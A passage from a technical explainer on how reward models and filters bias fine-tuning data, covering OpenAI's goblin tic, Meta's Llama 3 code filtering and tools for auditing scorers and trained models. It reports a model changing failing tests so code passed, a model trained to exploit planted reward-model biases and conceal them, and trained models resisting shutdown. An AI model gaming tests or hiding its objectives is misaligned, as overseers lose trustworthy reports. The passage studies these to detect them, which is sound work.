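| Either may approve, second scorer neutral | 55% | 24% |
| Either may approve, second scorer also favours bold type | 54% | 29% |

In the last row, the second scorer approves 60% of answers with bold type and 35% of the others. Accepting answers that either scorer approves reduces the shift because it admits many that the reward model would have rejected, including poor ones. Requiring both to approve makes the filter stricter without reducing the bias.

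Meta used an earlier Llama 3 model to filter some of its programming data. The model gave each answer one point for correct code and one for good style, and Meta kept only answers with both points. At first, the model trained on them did worse on benchmarks because this rule had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they met the earlier model's criteria.

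This restored the difficult prompts, but it also gave the judge more influence over their answers. Answers to easy prompts could pass unchanged, while answers to difficult ones were revised repeatedly to pass the same judge. Any stylistic bias in the judge would therefore be stronger in the data for hard programming problems.

Filtering revisions by running the code depends less on taste. In another part of the pipeline, Llama 3 wrote solutions and tests, then revised the solutions that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. But the model could also change a test that failed, so a revision could pass without fixing the code.

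### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

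A larger increase with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation. Mentions of the creatures were especially common in responses to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions describe a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". At those rates, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

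Those instructions could account for some of the difference without any fault in training. To look for another cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

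Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between prompts, but an output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. The reward might have favoured the word itself or the playfulness that came with it. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the output again would separate these explanations. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it does not show how large the advantage was.

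OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. A developer who tested the model only with the Nerdy instructions would have missed this.

The increase in ChatGPT itself was less even. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. Each personality has its own instructions, and a model told to be brief has less room for creature metaphors, so the uneven growth does not rule out a general change in the model.

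An increase of 3,881% made the word "goblin" about 40 times as common under Nerdy. Best-of-N selection can multiply a trait's frequency by at most N, so choosing the best of 30 answers could not cause this increase in one round if the model just reproduced the kept set. Reinforcement learning can, because it rewards the model's new outputs after each update. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected the word's use.

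A habit can grow this much and still be hard to find through manual testing. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong forum post, describes about an hour of testing in which basic single-turn chats with GPT models produced no unprompted mentions of goblins. OpenAI's percentages show how much the word's use grew, but not how often it appeared. If it appeared in one response in 1,000, a tester would have about a 90% chance of seeing none in 100 responses.

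### What OpenAI measured about the supervised loop

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a style, the model's outputs pick up a tic, and those outputs become supervised training data that strengthens the tic. The evidence is better for the reinforcement learning steps than for the supervised ones.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward for this purpose |
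| Some rewarded outputs contain the tic | Measured: outputs with creature words tended to score higher |
| The tic becomes more common in the model's outputs | Measured during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions |
| Those outputs enter the supervised data | Partly supported: a search of GPT-5.5's data found many examples with the words |
| Supervised training strengthens the tic | Inferred, without a comparison model |

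OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". After further investigation, it also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't report how many examples it found, how many came from each source or how the data compared with that for earlier models. GPT-5.5 could have learned the words from its supervised data, but these findings don't establish how much it did.

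GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. This fits the proposed loop. However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so its training may still have included the Nerdy reward. In that case, reinforcement learning alone could explain the increase. Training two copies of a model, one with the creature examples in its supervised data and one with ordinary examples in their place, would measure the effect of those examples.

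*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes a dataset that isolates the supervised step. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 10,000 general prompts under instructions that began like OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and added that every answer should include a goblin. The researchers kept only the answers that contained the word. One answer, to a user asking for the time in Perth, offers "ancient wisdom of the goblins". Training on this data involves no reward, so a model can learn to mention goblins only from the examples. But every example contains a goblin, a far higher share than a filter would normally produce from a rare word.

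OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures under GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop shows how much the personality had contributed to those mentions in everyday use, but not that the model had lost the tendency to make them. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered examples containing creature words out of the data.

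Those changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI told the model to avoid goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. The instruction can suppress the words in Codex without changing what the model learned. Because OpenAI changed both the reward and the training data, a decline in later models would not show which had done more to spread the habit.

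## Audits of the scorer, the kept data and the trained model

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a training reward by comparing outputs for the same task, but only after the habit had reached deployed models. A developer who filters revisions can look for a bias earlier by testing the reward model before it scores any revisions, comparing the kept revisions with the discarded ones before training, and comparing the trained model with a control before release. Counting traits in the kept data takes almost no time or compute, while training a control model takes the most.

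Most evidence on how well these checks work comes from ready-made answers and preference training, so the worked examples for filtered revisions use invented numbers.

### Testing the scorer on the pipeline's own revisions

A scorer's biases on a public benchmark can differ from its biases in a particular pipeline. Some reward models favour longer answers to general prompts but penalise padding in maths solutions. *One Bias After Another* also found that reward models favour the styles of particular language models, so a scorer may score one reviser's text differently from another's. Developers should therefore make their counterfactual pairs from revisions that their own reviser wrote.

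For the test, the developer draws a random sample of revisions from the pool and, for each trait, uses the double-rewrite method to make one pair from each revision. If the reward model would score the longer version higher in 60% of all such pairs, testing about 200 gives an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If the rate is 55%, the same chance of detection requires about 800 pairs. Testing length, formatting and hedging with 200 pairs each takes 1,200 rewrites and 1,200 scores, plus time to check that the rewrites changed only the intended trait.

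Auditing for hedging requires questions with known answers, so that the sample includes both right and wrong revisions. The method does not work for refusal. The closest substitute is to pair one of the reviser's own refusals with one of its answers to the same safe request, choosing short answers so that the two don't also differ much in length.

Because a win rate can overstate a bias's effect on the filter, developers should also compare the size of the bonus with the spread of scores in the pool. If scores follow a bell curve and a quarter of revisions pass the threshold, a bonus of 0.1 standard deviations raises a revision's chance of passing from 25% to 28%, and a bonus of 0.5 standard deviations raises it to 43%.

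Pair tests clearly detected the preference for lists that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had planted in a reward model. The tests showed almost no such preference in the model without the planted pairs, so they did not produce a false positive.

Pair tests miss traits nobody thought to test and habits the reviser adds to every revision. Lamparth and colleagues proved that these tests also can't certify a corrected reward model.

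### Comparing kept and discarded revisions

The filter has already sorted the revisions, so a developer needs only a program that counts tokens, list items, hedging phrases and refusals to compare the kept revisions with the rejected ones. This comparison directly measures how selection shifted these features, including the effects of whatever variation the reviser produced.

In an invented example, a reviser writes four revisions for each of 1,000 safe prompts, and the filter keeps the highest-scoring one for each prompt. The full pool of revisions averages 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 60, and the kept set averages 236. The selection shift is therefore 36 tokens, or 0.6 standard deviations. Picking one revision per prompt at random would usually give an average within 2 tokens of the pool's, so chance does not explain the shift.

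The discarded revisions average 188 tokens, 48 fewer than the kept ones. This gap is larger than the selection shift of 36 tokens because the shift compares the kept revisions with the whole pool, which includes them. The gap equals the shift divided by the share discarded (36/0.75 = 48). Developers who compare filters should use the same measure for each.

Audits should also take the filtering rule into account. By the bell-curve formula, a length shift of 0.6 standard deviations implies a correlation of 0.58 between length and score under best-of-4, but only 0.34 under best-of-16, because best-of-16 keeps a smaller share of the candidates.

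A threshold can also change the mix of prompts, so developers who use one should subtract the average length of each prompt's revisions from the length of each revision before comparing lengths.

#### Separating bias from merit

The kept revisions may be longer because they are better. To find out, people can rate the quality of a sample of revisions without seeing the scores or knowing which ones the filter kept. A regression then estimates how much each trait affects selection when the other traits and the quality ratings stay the same.

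Let $k$ be 1 for a kept revision and 0 for a discarded one, and let $g_j$ be trait $j$, measured in standard deviations from its average. The regression is

$$\frac{k}{\mathbb{E}[k]} = 1 + \sum_j b_j\, g_j + \text{error}.$$

Multiplying both sides by trait $i$ and averaging over the pool gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_i,k)}{\mathbb{E}[k]} = \sum_j \rho_{ij}\, b_j,$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between traits $i$ and $j$. The left side is the selection shift. The coefficient $b_j$ is the shift that trait $j$ would have if it were uncorrelated with everything else in the regression. Logistic regression is more usual for a yes-or-no outcome, but its coefficients do not add up to the shift in this way.

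The table gives invented results for the same pool. All the figures are in standard deviations.

| Trait | Selection shift | Coefficient without quality ratings | Coefficient with quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.60 | +0.54 | +0.30 |
| List items | +0.45 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Hedges | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Refusal | −0.16 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Rated quality | +0.70 | | +0.60 |

In this pool, length correlates at 0.5 with quality, 0.5 with list items and −0.4 with refusal, so the 36-token shift has four parts. The preference for length itself adds 18 tokens, the preference for quality adds another 18, and the preference for lists adds 6. The preference for refusals removes 6, because refusals are short.

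The filter favours refusals over other revisions with the same length, formatting, hedging and quality. Counting refusals would have hidden this preference, because they make up 20% of the pool but only 14% of the kept set. Their share falls because they are short and get low quality ratings, while the filter favours long, good revisions. Without its preference for refusals, the filter would have removed more of them.

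Removing a hedge from a correct answer may do no harm, so developers also need to estimate the hedging coefficient separately for correct and incorrect revisions, which they can do on questions with known answers.

Rating is the most time-consuming step. Rating all four revisions for 200 prompts at two minutes each takes about 27 hours and gives a standard error of about 0.07 on the length coefficient. Noise in the ratings also distorts the coefficients. If half the variation in the ratings were noise, the length coefficient would be 0.44 instead of 0.30, and the refusal coefficient 0.16 instead of 0.25. If the raters liked long answers, the regression would wrongly attribute some of the length bias to quality.

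#### How well the data predicts the model

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made a similar comparison on Dolci, an open dataset of preferred and rejected responses. They used a sparse autoencoder to break a language model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. For each group of related features, they measured how much more active it was in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs with DPO and measured the same features in its answers.

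The differences in the data explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed after training. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were harder to predict.

These figures would probably be lower for filtered revisions, because supervised fine-tuning does not train on the discarded revisions. Comparing results by kind of prompt is still useful for refusals, because it separates a preference for refusing unsafe requests from a preference for refusing harmless ones.

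Bhalla and colleagues also guarded against two errors that could affect a comparison of kept and discarded revisions. Longer responses can activate more features of every kind, so the researchers compared each group of examples with the rest of the dataset instead of with zero. They also split the data in half and dropped any difference that changed direction between the halves.

Reading the kept revisions is a weaker check than it seems. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but change some other behaviour in models trained on them. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

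Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 of these datasets and chose from eight possible side effects. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the effects. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, but it often answered that the trained model would resist being shut down. That answer was correct for 67% of the datasets, so giving it every time would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did.

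Across the whole collection, three language-model auditors all missed the intended effect in 20% of datasets. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so an auditor would probably miss fewer effects in ordinary data. But a developer still can't assume that revisions are safe to train on because they look harmless.

### Comparing the trained model with a control

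The developer gives the same new prompts to the filter-trained model and to a control trained on a random sample of the pool, then compares their response length, formatting, calibration, agreement with false beliefs, and refusals. Of the three audits, only this one can detect a change in behaviour that nobody could see in the data.

Calibration is how well a model's expressed confidence matches its accuracy, so counting hedges alone does not measure it. Suppose the control model answers 70% of questions correctly and hedges 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, which is 22% of all its answers. If filtering raises accuracy to 80% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 18%, which is harmless. The overall rate would also fall to about 18% if accuracy stayed the same and the model hedged only 37% of its wrong answers. The developer therefore has to compare how often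 the control and the filtered model hedge their wrong answers, not just how often they hedge overall.

To test whether the model agrees with false beliefs, the developer asks it factual questions with and without a user's wrong guess attached. The prompts should cover the subjects in the training data, because general tests can miss changes on particular subjects. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci increased flattering, uncritical answers to speculative physics questions, while scores on general tests of sycophancy barely changed.

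Measuring refusals requires both safe and unsafe prompts. After DPO on Dolci, models refused fewer harmful requests, which made them less safe, and fewer harmless ones, which made them more useful. A single refusal rate would have combined the two changes. When refusals are rare, the samples must be large. Detecting an increase from 5% to 8% on safe prompts takes about 1,060 answers from each model.

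The main drawback is having to train at least two models, and preferably several copies of each. Training a small model first may reveal problems early. Ye and colleagues found their datasets by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Of these datasets, 72% also had the intended effect on all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. Among datasets whose effects all three auditors had missed, 53% did.

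Those rates cover only effects that had already appeared in a small model, so they do not show how many of a large model's problems a small trial would miss. Some effects disappeared when the researchers trained the same model again, so one run without problems is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

Each of these audits starts with a list of traits. Other tools search for candidate biases automatically. A useful tool has to find most of the real biases without reporting too many false ones, but few of the published tests measure both.

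#### Explanations for a reward model's choices

*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to propose reasons why one response outscored another. A proposal passes if adding the feature it names and removing that feature both change the score as expected. Proposals that pass become examples for training the explainer further.

On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's and 19% to 23% of those from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Most proposals failed, and some that passed may also be wrong, because a quarter would pass if the rewrites moved scores up or down at random. That chance rate could be higher if rewriting tends to improve weak responses and spoil strong ones.

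*RewardExplainer* used 50 response pairs to identify six possible biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including biases toward padding, polished wording and repeating the user's own details. The model also seemed to reward more definite wording, such as "should expect" in place of "can expect", and precise ranges of uncertainty. A reward model may therefore favor both a confident tone and doubt expressed in numbers.

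Nobody planted these biases, so the experiment can't show how many others the tool missed. With only 50 pairs, a feature that matters in 2% of cases has a 36% chance of not appearing at all.

The researchers then trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had one of the six features. Its score on a test of resistance to such biases rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the features added only 2.5 points, which is modest evidence that the discovered biases matter.

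*BiasScope* (2026) searches for biases in LLM judges. It adds known biases to a test set and collects the judge's explanations of its mistakes. A second model uses these explanations to suggest further biases, which the tool then tests. The explanations may help the search, but they may be inaccurate, so the test matters more.

#### Patterns in the data

Ravuru and Srivastava's tool, UNMASK, uses a language model to propose surface patterns and write each one as a short program. It checks which patterns predict a label in one part of the data and whether they also predict it in another. It then edits the pattern out of examples and measures whether a trained classifier's predictions change. A developer could use "kept" and "discarded" as the labels and replace the classifier with the reward model.

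UNMASK reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns on a standard set of sentence pairs, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The ten included biases involving shared words and negation that earlier researchers had documented. Nine affected the predictions of BERT, an older language model, and six affected those of a related model, RoBERTa. The rest, one for BERT and four for RoBERTa, were real patterns in the data but false alarms about the model.

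The pattern most strongly associated with a label failed the test for both models, but the test had only 27 edited examples of it, too few to rule out a moderate effect. In the film-review test, the editing step confirmed none of the sentiment words, which suggests that the step can reject strong but legitimate patterns.

In a dataset of online comments, people had labelled eight identity groups that can mislead classifiers. UNMASK's patterns recovered six of them without the labels but missed "male" and "female". A run costs about $9.54 in language-model fees, most of it for writing the edits.

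The tool can find only patterns that a program can check, so it would detect bullet points and apologies more easily than a condescending tone. Ravuru and Srivastava also did not run the editing step on a reward model.

#### The model with 52 planted biases

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers investigated the model, and not all of them succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

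Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built an open version from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it to exploit 46 of the biases and held out five to see whether the behaviour would spread to them. Before the model was trained to conceal its biases, it often described them when questioned. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner knew what to look for.

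Asking a model about habits it picked up from filtered revisions, such as using headings and flat assertions, would not be a reliable audit. The planted model could describe its biases because it had read about them. A model trained on filtered revisions may have no explanation to give, even though a filter would not normally teach it to hide anything.

Sheshadri and colleagues also compared two ways of teaching the behaviour. The model trained with DPO exploited the held-out biases, but the one trained only on high-scoring answers did not. Supervised training on filtered revisions may therefore spread a bias less widely than preference training. This is one experiment with artificial biases, so it is weak evidence about real ones.

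#### Words that become more likely

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) searched the open version automatically. It runs a model and its fine-tuned version on the same unrelated web text, finds the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning at each position, and lists those that recur most often across positions. A thousand short texts are usually enough, so the search takes far less effort than tens of hours of expert work.

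One pass found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language involved in another planted bias. What the search could find depended on the text used. With Spanish or multilingual text, it found words for colours, which pointed to a bias about Spanish answers. With maths problems, it found a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

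Kocher and colleagues matched these tokens to a list of known biases, which a real auditor would not have, and they do not give a false-alarm rate for this test. For example, they matched the word "math" to a bias towards reassuring users that maths is difficult, but an auditor without the list could tell from the word only that the bias involved maths. The planted biases also came from documents full of distinctive words. A preference for longer answers has no such vocabulary, so this method would probably miss it.

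For filtered revisions, the control model would make a better comparison than the original model. The control model and the model under audit would both have learned the words the reviser tends to use, so the remaining differences between them would come mainly from the filter.

#### Directions in a model's internal activity

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which represent a trait as a direction in a model's internal activations. The direction is the average activation for responses that show the trait minus the average for responses that do not. A developer can score each revision by how far its activations lie along that direction, and compare kept and discarded revisions on traits that are hard to count, such as warmth or flattery.

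This method requires the developer to name the trait first, so it finds hidden examples of a listed bias more readily than it finds unlisted biases. Ye and colleagues mention it as one way to screen training data, and they offer their datasets for testing how many side effects such methods miss.

Bhalla and colleagues used a model's internal activity to build detectors for single formatting habits, such as bold type or tables. Some detectors responded to formatted text in general, so filtering the data with one of them reduced the other habits too. These detectors could also raise false alarms, and a developer who got a high score for "bold type" would still have to count the bold type to confirm it. Features from the sparse autoencoder were more specific but reduced formatting less overall.

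Similar directions can track changes in a model during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives the model 115 neutral prompts at each checkpoint and measures its movement along seven directions, including confidence and sycophancy. This could reveal drift early enough to stop training before it finishes.

Once an audit finds an odd behaviour in the trained model, the developer has to find its source. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes one tool that searches models for unintended behaviours and another that traces them to patterns in the training data. With filtered revisions, the developer could check whether the pattern was already common in the pool or became so only in the kept set.

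### Matching the audit to the bias

A developer with a limited budget can start with the check that best suits each bias. None of the evidence in this table comes from models trained on filtered revisions.

| Bias | Audit most likely to catch it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare kept and discarded revisions, with blind quality ratings | Tests of reward models, including those in *One Bias After Another*, found preferences for both longer and shorter answers, depending on the material. The pipeline's own data is therefore the safest guide. |
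| Confident tone | Score hedged and flat versions of right and wrong revisions | This test exposed the preference for flat answers in *One Bias After Another*, though on ready-made answers. |
| Formatting | Score the same revision with and without the formatting | This test detected the preference for lists that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had planted in a reward model. |
| Evasive refusal | Compare the trained model with a control on safe and unsafe prompts | Separate tests by Bhalla and colleagues showed refusals falling on both kinds of prompt after DPO. A count of refusals in the kept data can hide the bias, as in the invented example. |
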